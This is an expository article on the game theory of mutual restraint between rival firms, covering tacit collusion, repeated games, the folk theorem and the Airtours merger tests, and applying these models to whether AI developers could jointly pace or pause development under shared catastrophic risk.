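# When mutual restraint between competing firms breaks down

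## What mutual restraint is and what holds it together

Rival firms show mutual restraint when each competes less hard than would maximize its short-run profit, on condition that the others do the same. Each firm holds back because it expects to lose more from its rivals' reaction than it would gain by competing harder, not because a contract requires it. Economists have studied this pattern mainly in prices, where they usually call it tacit collusion, but the same reasoning applies to output, capacity, investment and the timing of new products.

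Two firms that sell the same cement in the same region might both charge well above cost, with neither undercutting the other. The sellers gain, but builders pay more, and some projects that would have gone ahead at a lower price never start. Similarly, two AI developers might each have a model they could put on sale this month but wait until they have finished their safety tests. Each would stop waiting if the other released first. The wait benefits people whom a badly tested model might have harmed, and the developers avoid the damage of a public failure. But investors wait longer for revenue, and customers lose some months of use, with little benefit in return if the tests find nothing that matters.

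Competition authorities already count delay as something firms may coordinate on. The European Commission (2026) published new draft merger guidelines on 30 April 2026 and planned to finish the review in the fourth quarter. The copy of the draft that the industry group ERT (2026) returned with its own edits lists delayed innovation and delayed product launches alongside high prices. A delay can protect the public or harm buyers, depending on what happens during it, but the same mechanism keeps two firms to it in both cases.

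### The dilemma in a single round

Suppose each firm chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back or compete. The figures below are one firm's profit. They are illustrative, and only their proportions matter.

| | Rival holds back | Rival competes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm holds back** | 10 | less than 4 |
| **Firm competes** | 18 | 4 |

A firm earns more by competing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the firm earns 18 by competing and 10 by holding back. If the rival competes, the firm earns 4 by competing and less by holding back. Both firms therefore compete and earn 4, though each would have earned 10 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and mutual competition is its Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Promises to hold back don't change this outcome, because a firm that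 fully believed its rival's promise would still earn 18 by breaking its own.

### What repetition adds

Most firms meet their rivals more than once. A repeated game is a model in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can react to what the others did before. Firms can therefore punish a rival's deviation, which is its departure from the restraint the others are still observing.

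How much weight a firm gives to future profit depends on its discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of profit next period. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a study for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) set the discount factor at 1/(1 + R) for a firm that can borrow and lend without risk at interest rate R. Relationships can also end because a firm fails or a product becomes obsolete, so this figure has to be multiplied by the probability of another round. With an interest rate of 10% per period and a 60% chance of another round, δ is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55.

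A trigger strategy is a plan to hold back until someone deviates and then to compete hard, for ever or for a set time. The for-ever version, which economists call the grim trigger, gives the simplest arithmetic. If both firms follow it and neither deviates, each earns 10 in every period, a stream worth 10/(1 − δ) today. A firm that deviates earns 18 now and 4 in every later period, worth 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Restraint holds if

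10/(1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 10 ≥ 18 − 14δ, and so

δ ≥ (18 − 10)/(18 − 4) = 8/14 ≈ 0.57.

This is the critical discount factor, the lowest at which restraint is at least as profitable as deviating. For any set of profits, it equals the one-time gain from deviating divided by the difference between the deviator's profit and the profit under mutual competition.

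| Discount factor | Value of holding back | Value of deviating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.57 (exactly 4/7) | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| 0.70 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| 0.90 | 100.0 | 54.0 |

The firm with the 60% chance of another round would deviate, but at the same interest rate, a chance of about 63% would have been enough to stop it.

A deviator gains 8 once and loses 6 in every period afterwards. Anything that increases the gain or reduces the loss makes restraint harder to sustain. If a lone deviator could earn 30 instead of 18, the threshold would rise to 20/26, about 0.77. If mutual competition left each firm 7 instead of 4, the threshold would rise to 8/11, about 0.73. Higher profits under competition weaken restraint because firms have less to lose if competition returns.

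Temporary retaliation can be enough to deter deviation. At a discount factor of 0.9, two periods of mutual competition cost the deviator 5.4 + 4.9 in today's money, more than the 8 it gained. At 0.7 the firms need three periods, and at 0.6 they need five. Near the threshold discount factor, only very long retaliation works, so the firms cannot return to restraint soon after a deviation.

Ivaldi and colleagues set two conditions for retaliation. It must impose a loss large enough to deter deviation, and it must be in the firms' own interest to carry out once one of them has deviated. A return to ordinary competition always meets the second condition, since a firm facing a competing rival can do no better than 4, but the loss it imposes may be too small to deter. Harsher measures impose larger losses but also cost the retaliating firms money, so those firms need a longer-term reason to carry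 them out. The study's example is Compagnie Maritime Belge, a European case in which shipping lines allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to sail head to head against a targeted competitor.

### Equal firms that compete on price

The base case in the study by Ivaldi and colleagues is starker than the 10/18/4 example. Several firms sell an identical good at the same unit cost, and buyers go to whoever is cheapest. Competition drives the price down to cost and profit to zero. If n firms instead keep the price up and share a total profit π, each earns π/n per period. A firm that shaves its price slightly takes the whole of π for one period and nothing after that. Restraint holds if

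(π/n) × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

To sustain restraint, two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.50, three need 0.67, four need 0.75 and ten need 0.90. Total profit cancels out of the calculation, so restraint is no harder to sustain in a big market than in a small one. With a discount factor of 0.60, two firms could sustain even the monopoly price, while three would have to sell at cost. The threshold for two firms is below the 0.57 in the earlier example because retaliation here eliminates all profit, whereas the firms in that example still earned 4 during retaliation.

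The all-or-nothing result comes from the simple set-up, as noted in the study. Richer models have two thresholds for the discount factor. Below the lower one, firms can't sustain any restraint, and above the upper one, they can sustain full restraint. In between, they can sustain some restraint, and more as the discount factor rises. For example, two AI developers might manage to wait one month for each other's safety tests but not six, if the longer wait makes jumping ahead more tempting.

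The critical discount factor also shows how market conditions affect restraint, which is harder to sustain when the factor is higher. If two price-setting firms face a market that grows at rate g per period, the threshold is 1/(2(1 + g)). Growth of 25% lowers it from 0.50 to 0.40 because future profits are larger relative to today's, while a decline of 20% raises it to about 0.63. Temporary booms make restraint harder. When demand swings at random by a share ε above and below its average, the threshold is (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), or 0.60 for swings of 50%, because a firm that deviates at the peak captures an unusually large market and later loses only average profits to retaliation.

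The growth result assumes a fixed number of firms, an assumption that matters a good deal for AI. Ivaldi and colleagues note that growing markets tend to attract entrants, that entry makes restraint harder, and that growth may well weaken restraint overall where barriers to entry are low. Fast growth alone is thus weak evidence for or against restraint lasting.

### The folk theorem and its limit

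Repetition can support other patterns besides holding back in every period. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) uses the threat described above, a permanent return to the one-shot equilibrium. If players are patient enough, this threat can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player more than the one-shot equilibrium does. In the example, that includes any feasible pattern that gives each firm an average above 4.

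Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, replaced the one-shot equilibrium with a lower floor, the minimax payoff. This is the lowest payoff that the other players can force on someone who responds as well as possible. Any feasible outcome that gives every player more than this can arise if the players are patient enough. The result always holds for two players, but for three or more it needs a technical condition that makes it possible to reward those who carry out a punishment. In the two-player proof, both players respond to a deviation by taking the actions that hurt the opponent most for a set number of periods, then return to the original pattern. A player who fails to carry out the punishment is punished in turn.

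Game theorists call results of this kind the folk theorem. In the 10/18/4 example the two floors are the same, because the worst a rival can do is compete, and a firm's best reply to that earns 4. No harsher punishment exists, so below 0.57 no plan can keep both firms holding back in every period.

A discount factor above 0.57 makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. As Rasmusen (1992) summarises the theorem, an infinitely repeated game has many equilibrium outcomes. Permanent mutual competition is one of them at every discount factor, because a firm that expects its rival to compete whatever happens only loses money by holding back. With a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is worth 100 to each firm and permanent competition is worth 40, yet both are equilibria, and the firms may get stuck in the less profitable one. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory does not predict which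 equilibrium an industry will reach.

The inequality is therefore necessary for restraint but not sufficient. If AI developers care about the long run, that shows only that they could hold back. Concluding that they will also requires evidence about what each developer expects the others to do.

The basic theorem also assumes that the players never know which round is the last. Fudenberg and Maskin note that when a prisoner's dilemma has a fixed and known final round, the only equilibrium is to compete from the start. They add, however, that anecdotes and experiments both suggest that players cooperate in long finite games.

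### Tacit coordination and explicit agreement

Firms can align their expectations by talking. In an explicit agreement, they name a price or a date and promise each other to keep to it. Tacit coordination is mutual restraint without an agreement, based on how each firm expects the others to react. It need not involve any communication.

Oxera's *Package deal*, an article by an economics consultancy, separates the problem of agreeing on terms from the problem of keeping to them. Talking helps firms agree on terms but does little to make them keep to them, because firms generally cannot ask a court to enforce an illegal cartel. A firm that has promised restraint faces the same choice between 18 now and 10 in every period as a firm that never spoke to its rivals. Oxera's example uses profits of 3, 4 and 1 instead of 10, 18 and 4, which puts its threshold at one third, but the calculation is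 the same whether or not the firms have met.

Firms find it hard to settle on terms without talking when they compete on several things at once. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether rivals who avoid price cuts must also avoid quality improvements, and whether a Christmas promotion breaks the understanding. AI developers would have similar difficulty. One might offer a limited preview to paying customers without considering it a release, then be surprised when a rival that did consider it one retaliated. Following a leader avoids some of this difficulty. The Commission's draft guidelines, in ERT's edited copy, describe copying the market leader's price rises or product releases as one of the easiest ways for firms to reach a common view.

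Lawyers draw the line elsewhere. EU competition law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", and tacit coordination often escapes because the evidence shows neither. Oxera notes that US antitrust law typically does not prohibit tacit coordination at all, because courts can hardly order firms to stop taking account of one another. Conversely, firms that agree on prices can break EU law even if they cannot punish a cheat and the agreement never had a chance of lasting. An Advocate General at the EU's top court compared this to drunk driving, which is an offence whether or not anyone gets hurt. An agreed pause in AI development could raise the same legal question, whatever its purpose.

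### Collapse, failure to form, and price wars

Low profits at one moment do not show whether restraint has broken down. In the example, if restraint never forms, each firm earns 4 from the start. If it collapses, both firms earn 10 for a while, then one earns 18, and then both earn 4 with no recovery. A sequence such as 10, 10, 4, 4, 4, 10, 10 points to a temporary price war within an arrangement that still works. Where firms cannot see each other's prices, occasional retaliation may be what maintains restraint, and an unexpected fall in demand can trigger it even when nobody has cheated.

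These histories need different explanations. Restraint may fail to form because the discount factor is too low or because each firm expects the worst of the others. Reassurance might be enough to solve the second problem, but it will not solve the first. A collapse suggests that something changed. In the price-setting case with a discount factor of 0.60, the arrival of a third equal firm would be enough to cause one. A price war is hard to tell from a collapse while it is under way, because they differ in whether restraint later returns. A short record is therefore poor evidence of whether an arrangement has failed or survived.

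### The three Airtours tests

The best-known practical version of this theory comes from a dispute over a merger between two British tour operators, Airtours and First Choice, which the European Commission blocked in 1999. The merger would have left three large operators with about 80% of the British market for short-haul package holidays. The Commission feared that all three would then offer fewer holidays than demand called for, because each would know that if it expanded, the others might too, leaving them all with unsold trips. The alleged restraint was in capacity, so the case resembles AI developers limiting their pace more closely than a price cartel does.

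In June 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance annulled the ban on the Airtours/First Choice merger, the first time an EU court had overturned a merger prohibition, according to the case note *Case T-342/99 Airtours v. Commission*. The court named three conditions for this kind of coordination, and Agence Europe's *Court annuls Commission decision to refuse to authorise Airtours/First Choice merger* (2002) reported that it found none of them met. The conditions concern whether restraint can last. The Commission's 2026 draft adds a separate requirement about how firms settle on the terms of restraint. Oxera argues that the court's conditions apply equally well to explicit cartels, because a cartel that fails them cannot keep its members to their agreement either.

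- **Rivals can observe one another.** Each firm must learn, precisely and quickly enough, whether the others are keeping to the common policy. In the example, the deviator's profit drops from 18 to 4 only once its rival has noticed. A product launch is public. The training run that precedes it may not be.

- **Retaliation deters.** Each firm must expect that an aggressive move will provoke the same from its rivals and so bring no lasting benefit. This is the inequality itself, together with the requirement that the threat be believable. An AI developer that expects a permanent lead from releasing early has little to fear from rivals who release a few months later.

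- **Outsiders cannot undo the result.** Neither newcomers nor existing competitors outside the arrangement, nor customers who take their business elsewhere, may be able to spoil it. If they can, the 10 that each firm was supposed to earn by holding back never arrives. Two developers who wait for each other's safety tests give up sales for nothing if a third releases a comparable model in the meantime, and the public gets the risk anyway.

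## Restraint on development speed when rivals share a danger

An AI developer that builds new systems faster than its safety work progresses risks a disaster that would end both its own profits and its rival's, whereas a cement firm that undercuts its rival risks only a price war. The developer may therefore not want to exploit a rival that holds back. But holding back alone gives it little protection, because its rival could still cause a disaster that would harm it just as much.

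Suppose that in the 10/18/4 example, if one or both firms race, a disaster follows with probability d and leaves everyone with nothing. If its rival holds back, a firm gets 10 from holding back and an expected 18(1 − d) from racing. It therefore prefers to hold back if d exceeds 4/9, about 44%, even if the rival would never retaliate. If its rival races, the firm expects 4(1 − d) from racing and some smaller number times the same (1 − d) from holding back. Because the danger is the same either way, racing is still better for the firm at any d below 1.

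### Dilemmas and assurance problems

Below 44%, the example is still a prisoner's dilemma. Above 44%, it becomes an assurance problem, also known as a stag hunt. Each firm now does best by matching its rival, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both firms prefer restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm gains by racing even when its rival holds back, and only the prospect of retaliation stops it. In an assurance problem, a firm races because it expects its rival to race, so good evidence that the rival intends to hold back may be enough to prevent it.

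*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, works out where one game turns into the other when disaster is worse than earning nothing. Let W be the value of winning the race and |D| the badness of disaster, both measured from a world in which nobody builds the dangerous system. The switch comes at a disaster probability of

W/(W + |D|).

The threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The formula doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because it applies to a firm whose rival has stopped, and that firm cannot lose.

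The result depends heavily on what the decision-maker counts. A commenter on the essay objected that building superintelligence quickly could allow the person deciding to live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. That would make W very large and raise the threshold.

Governments also have to decide whether to race their rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing as the claim that each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. It replies that this claim overestimates the gains from racing and ignores that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. According to a summary in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled a two-player race and found that it becomes a coordination game when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first.

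### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In these comparisons each player chooses once, but in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment and immediately see what the other does. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full-speed racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

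There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes, given that it has not struck yet. The hazard stays the same or rises as the more capable firm gets further ahead of safety, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, which is the only effect of a disaster that the firms care about.

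A firm's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh assume α is larger than β, so profits grow when both firms advance together. Firms discount future profit at rate r.

Pacing means that both firms advance at speed g, exactly along the safety threshold. Their profits grow at g(α − β) with no danger, and each unit of today's profit is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) in total. If both race instead, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the firms face the hazard. With a constant hazard λ, racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is therefore worth more than racing when

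λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

This is the lower of the model's two cutoffs, and it equals the extra profit growth the firms get when both race instead of pace. The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the extra growth one firm gets from racing instead of pacing while its rival's path stays the same. When the hazard rises with distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, which is the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

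With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The table shows what one firm would earn, per unit of its initial profit, if both firms started at the threshold and kept to one speed for ever. It applies the model's formulas with r = 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold.

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Firm races, rival paces | Firm paces, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
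| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.303 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.256 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.238 |

**Low danger (below 0.5).** Permanent pacing is impossible. At a hazard of 0.3, each firm earns 0.435 if both race and 0.400 if both pace, so the firms face no dilemma and prefer to race. The public might not, since profits leave out everyone else's losses. Threats cannot change this, because a firm that races from a level start sets the frontier itself and faces the same danger whatever its rival does. The worst the rival can do to its profit is race too, which still leaves it at least 0.435. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, racing for ever is the only equilibrium outcome from a level start on the threshold.

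**Intermediate danger (0.5 to 1.0).** Racing and pacing are both equilibria. The row for 0.9 shows a prisoner's dilemma, because racing earns more than pacing against a pacing rival (0.417 against 0.400) and against a racing one (0.345 against 0.256). Repeated interaction can still sustain pacing, because a firm that starts racing keeps earning 0.417 only while its rival paces. If the rival responds at once by racing, the firm earns 0.345, which is less than the 0.400 it would earn if both paced.

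A lone slowdown can fail in this region even when the firm that slows is ahead. In an example by Fudenberg and Koh with an effective hazard of 0.9, the leader stands on the safety threshold with a lead of 0.10 and slows to 0.5 while its rival races. The rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then the leader's profit stays flat, and that interval is worth about 0.150. What follows depends on the rival:

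- If the rival starts pacing too, the rest is worth about 0.220 and the leader gets 0.370 in total.
- If the rival keeps racing, so that the leader has to resume as well, the rest is worth about 0.189 and the total is 0.3396.

Racing from the start would have given the leader 0.3448. If the rival never slows, the leader gives up its lead for a short period of safety. The same slowdown would have benefited the leader a good deal if the rival had slowed too.

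**High danger (above 1.0).** Pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing in every situation no longer is. At a hazard of 1.2, a firm whose rival paces earns 0.400 by pacing and 0.370 by racing, so it has no reason to deviate. The table row is now an assurance problem, because a firm whose rival always races would still do better to always race than to always pace. But firms in the model can change speed, and a leader on the threshold would gain by pacing for a while even against a follower that always races, because the danger it avoids outweighs the lead it loses. Neither firm would therefore carry out a plan to race in every situation, and its rival has no reason to expect it to.

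### What the threat of a race can sustain

Fudenberg and Koh prove a result for many profit functions when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. If the firms start level on the threshold, permanent pacing is an equilibrium outcome exactly when each firm values joint pacing at least as highly as joint racing, both now and at every capability level it would later reach. The threat of a permanent race after any deviation (a grim trigger) is enough to sustain pacing, and it is credible because racing is the best reply to racing.

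In the pricing examples, restraint had to be worth more than a one-time gain from cheating. That gain disappears here because the rival reacts immediately, though it returns when firms can hide their progress for a time. The firms also cannot sustain permanent pacing, even today, if one developer expects some future system to be so profitable that it would rather race.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because a firm that paces gives up less growth. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.3, which is too low to support pacing when g is 0.5, then falls in the intermediate region, and when g is 0.9 it falls in the high region. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from safety, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g gets to 1, that is, even when safety progresses almost as fast as development.

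Patience matters less for restraint on development speed than for restraint on prices. It favours pacing when the hazard rises during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous stages. When the hazard is constant, the discount rate does not affect either cutoff.

Restraint is also weaker when it starts late. If capability is already far above the threshold, waiting for safety means giving up growth while the existing models remain dangerous, so the firms may prefer to keep racing. With the example's numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, firms level with each other would wait only if capability were less than about 0.06 above the threshold.

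The cutoffs are also high. Suppose that racing together would raise two developers' annual profit growth by 20 percentage points. Pacing would then require a hazard above 0.2 a year, or about an 18% chance of disaster within twelve months. A booming market raises the cutoff because the firms have more growth to give up. Fudenberg and Koh note that the cutoff would be lower for firms that also counted some of society's losses.

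For some parameter values in the intermediate region, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing, accept some danger and both earn more than they would by pacing. Firms that managed to coordinate might therefore settle on something riskier than pacing.

### When a firm that stops cannot restart

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at full speed until they stop, and treats stopping as permanent. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from the technology it already has. The danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it disappears once both firms have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh first circulated the model in July 2026, prompted by remarks from the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic that they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too.

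If each firm knows that the other is rational and sees immediately when it stops, the two firms advance the frontier only a limited distance. They go at least as far as a monopolist, which would continue until the hazard outweighed the proportional increase in profit from further progress. They go no further than the point at which a firm would stop if it assumed its rival's technology would stay at the current level. That firm overestimates the gains from continuing, because a real rival would advance as well. If even that firm would stop, a real one would too, provided it expected its rival to follow. It can expect this because the rival will see the stop and then have no reason to continue alone.

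The gap between the two limits can be large. In one of the paper's examples, technology enlarges the prize at a rate of 0.3 and also shifts market share towards the leader. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4 as technology advances. With a moderate effect on market share (a sensitivity of 1), the lower limit is a technology level of about 1.9, where the hazard is 0.43, and the upper limit is about 3.5, where the hazard is 0.80. If technology had no effect on market share, both limits would be about 1.0.

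### How much trust stopping requires

The upper limit depends on each firm being sure that its rival would stop. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be one that never stops, whatever the danger. They use a constant hazard high enough that two ordinary firms would both want to stop immediately.

In the main numerical example, the discount rate is 0.1, the hazard is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. Per unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing for ever is worth about 1.18, and stopping while the rival races on for ever is worth about 0.74. If news of a stop takes two units of time to arrive on average, the model's formulas divide a firm's trust in its rival into three zones.

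| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms race for ever in every equilibrium, and disaster is certain |
| About 9% to 17% | Stopping at once and racing for ever are both equilibria |
| Above about 17% | Stopping at once is an equilibrium, and a permanent race between two willing firms becomes unlikely |

When two firms are supposed to stop at the same time, each takes a gamble by stopping. If the rival never stops, the firm loses about 0.44 compared with racing. If the rival does stop, the firm gains about 4.5 compared with waiting for confirmation and stopping later. Stopping is therefore worthwhile once the odds that the rival is willing exceed 0.44/4.5, or a chance of about 9%. Stopping first and hoping that the rival follows requires more trust, because the firm loses ground and the danger continues until the rival learns that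 it has stopped. This requirement sets the 17% boundary. Above it, the chance that two willing firms still race forever has an upper limit that falls quickly as trust grows. The limit is about 4% if each firm gives the other a 50% chance of being willing.

These thresholds are low mainly because the example assumes an extreme danger, with a hazard ten times the discount rate. Developers need more trust in each other when the technology is less dangerous. If the hazard were 0.55, just above the level at which joint stopping becomes attractive, then under the same formulas firms would race to disaster in every equilibrium unless a firm believed there was at least a 44% chance that its rival was willing to stop.

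Faster news does not always help, because it also makes waiting for confirmation more attractive. Even with instant news, firms still need a minimum level of trust.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Both models have two firms. The upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* also holds for any number of firms if every firm can see when another stops. But *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models firms that divide resources between speed and safety, finds that when there are enough firms, they race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value.

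The models also tie the danger to the leader's capability alone, so a firm level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes instead that each developer adds its own hazard. A lone slowdown then reduces the danger somewhat, but the firm still counts only its own share of the hazard it adds, and its rivals slow only part of the way in response. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing developers pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a chance of about 4%. Each developer in the model chooses one constant research share, so they cannot reward or punish one another. The gap therefore indicates how much is at stake when mutual restraint is missing,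 but not whether the developers could have sustained it.

Slowing down helps only if safety work continues in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. Gan shows that if the danger came only from having powerful models in use and safety knowledge did not accumulate, slower development would simply prolong the exposure. In practice, safety research needs staff, computing power and access to advanced models, and the developers supply much of this.

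It is also unclear when the danger ends, and the value of a pause depends on the answer. In the two-country simulations in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a joint 24-month pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe if the danger ends for everyone once the first country gets through the critical period. If the second country still has to get through its own critical period, the chance is 79%, almost the same as the 80% in the paper's full-speed race.

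In the first version of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that persists after everyone has stopped. Restraint then depends on how fast the danger grows with further progress, rather than on how high it is. A severe but constant danger would not stop the race, because stopping would not remove it. A higher background danger can even prolong the race, since firms that expect to lose everything anyway have less to protect. If stopped firms could restart, the upper limit on the frontier would also disappear, and threats to resume might then sustain a longer race or a much earlier stop.

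Tan's result is far more pessimistic. In Tan's race, the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe hits both players equally. The loss from a catastrophe appears in both players' payoffs and cancels out when they decide whether to deploy now or wait, so even an enormous danger does not slow them. The last column of the table above shows the same pattern, since a firm that starts level with a permanently racing rival does better by racing, however high the hazard. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let the rival respond to a slowdown. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether a rival that is already racing would react before the race is decided.

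### When one firm thinks the danger is small

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard and agree on it. Suppose instead that, in the example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0, a worried firm puts the constant hazard at 0.9 and a sceptical firm puts it at 0.3. The sceptical firm expects 0.435 from a race and 0.400 from joint pacing, so it races. The other firm can only threaten to race too, which doesn't deter the sceptical firm because it prefers a race to joint pacing. Against a racing rival, the worried firm expects 0.345 from racing and 0.256 from pacing, so it also races, although it believes that both firms would be better off if both paced.

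The lower of the two estimates therefore determines whether pacing is possible, and the firms don't need to agree on a figure. If one put the hazard at 0.6 and the other at 0.9, both estimates would be above the lower cutoff, and the threat of a race could still hold the firms to pacing. Disagreement destroys restraint when one firm's estimate is below that cutoff. Reassuring that firm about its rival's good faith does not help, because it was never afraid of being exploited.

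Firms may also not know what their rivals believe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) includes a version of its model in which players disagree about how much investment safety requires but know each other's views accurately, whereas real developers have to guess. A rival that privately thinks the danger is small behaves much like the type that never stops, so the trust problem can arise even between two rational firms. Public statements of concern are weak evidence, since a sceptical developer would also profit from persuading its rivals to slow down.

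Leading executives have given different estimates of the danger. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the probability of disaster at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is probably not negligible. Even the higher estimates might not lead firms that care only about profit to slow down together. A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is a hazard of about 0.01 a year, far below the 0.2 needed for restraint if racing adds 20 percentage points to annual profit growth. But under the essay's formula, the same 10% is enough for someone to prefer a mutual stop if they consider disaster more than nine times as bad as winning is good. Whether developers who agree on the danger can hold back may therefore depend on how much their leaders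 care about losses other than the firm's own.

More evidence might bring the estimates together, but only if developers agree on what counts as evidence. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses a dispute in which one side held that arguments for existential risk from AI contain no testable claims, while the other believed it had described a testable scenario. The paper traces part of the disagreement to what kind of claim each side would accept as evidence. Shared test results could settle how often a model misbehaves in tests, but they would do less to persuade a developer who does not believe that such behaviour is a sign of disaster to come.

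## Short horizons and prizes for being ahead at the end

Two developers who agree on the danger and trust each other may still stop holding back if they can foresee the end of their rivalry. The threat of retaliation deters them only while enough time remains for retaliation to hurt. A prize for whoever is ahead at the end weakens restraint further because it increases the potential gain from deviating.

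### Unravelling from a known last round

Suppose the two firms in the 10/18/4 example know that they will meet exactly ten times. In round ten, no later profits depend on what a firm does, so both compete. In round nine, each firm expects competition in round ten whatever happens now, so holding back would gain it nothing and both compete again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. Without discounting, each firm earns 40 over the ten rounds, though both could have earned 100.

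Restraint breaks down over a thousand rounds just as it does over ten, provided that both firms know the number of rounds, both reason this way, and each is sure that the other does. The argument also requires a last round in which the firms can no longer reward or punish each other.

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, studied games in which play in the last round can depend on earlier behaviour. This is impossible in the prisoner's dilemma, because a single round has only one equilibrium. If a single round has several equilibria, and each player prefers some to others, the players can let past conduct decide which one they play at the end. Under weak conditions, a long enough game then has equilibria whose average payoffs come close to any feasible outcome that gives each player more than its minimax payoff.

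For example, suppose that after round ten the firms decide whether to adopt a common technical standard, worth 12 to each if both adopt it and nothing if either stays out. Both adopting and both staying out are equilibria, so the firms can plan to adopt the standard if nobody has deviated and to stay out otherwise. A firm that deviates in round ten then gains 8 but loses 12, and one that deviates earlier loses even more. Any standard worth more than 8 to each firm would protect restraint in all ten rounds.

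In a later synthesis, *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1998) treat every repeated game as a series of rounds followed by an end-game. Whether restraint can last depends on whether players can threaten each other with a large enough loss in the end-game, not on whether the game is finite. They also show that restraint can fail in a game with no last round. In their example, restraint earns each player 2, mutual competition 0 and lone deviation 5, while the victim of a deviation loses 3. The critical discount factor, below which restraint cannot last, is 0.6. The players' actual discount factor starts near 1 and slowly falls towards 0.5, and they compete from the first round, however slow the fall. If a deviator earned only 4, the critical factor would be 0.5, the actual factor would always stay above it, and restraint could last.

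Restraint in an AI market can therefore unravel even if the market has no set end date. Developers may only need to foresee a time when the future will matter too little to sustain restraint.

### Doubt about the rival

Backward induction also fails when a firm is slightly unsure what kind of rival it faces. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, suppose that one player sees a small chance that the other always plays tit-for-tat, holding back at first and then copying the opponent's previous move. An ordinary rival that competes without provocation reveals that it is not a tit-for-tat player, and both players then compete until the end. While many rounds remain, the rival therefore does better to imitate a tit-for-tat player. The number of rounds in which either player competes has an upper limit that depends on the size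 of the doubt but not on the length of the game.

If the victim of a deviation earns 1 in the 10/18/4 example and the doubt is 10%, the proof guarantees the imitation only while at least 69 rounds remain, which is more than 17 years if rounds are quarterly. But Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are loose and mention a case in which players should compete only in the last round.

Another version of the model is closer to the position of AI developers. Each player suspects that the other may prefer to hold back as long as its rival does too, as a developer would if it thought the danger great enough. Restraint can then last until the final few rounds, but the same game also has equilibria without restraint. And if everyone knows that one developer would race against a rival that holds back, doubt about the other developer's motives cannot support restraint.

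### Endings that nobody can date

Firms rarely know which round will be their last. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even slight gaps in the players' shared knowledge of the number of rounds make cooperation possible. In the simplest case, the rivalry has the same chance of ending after each round, and that chance lowers the discount factor.

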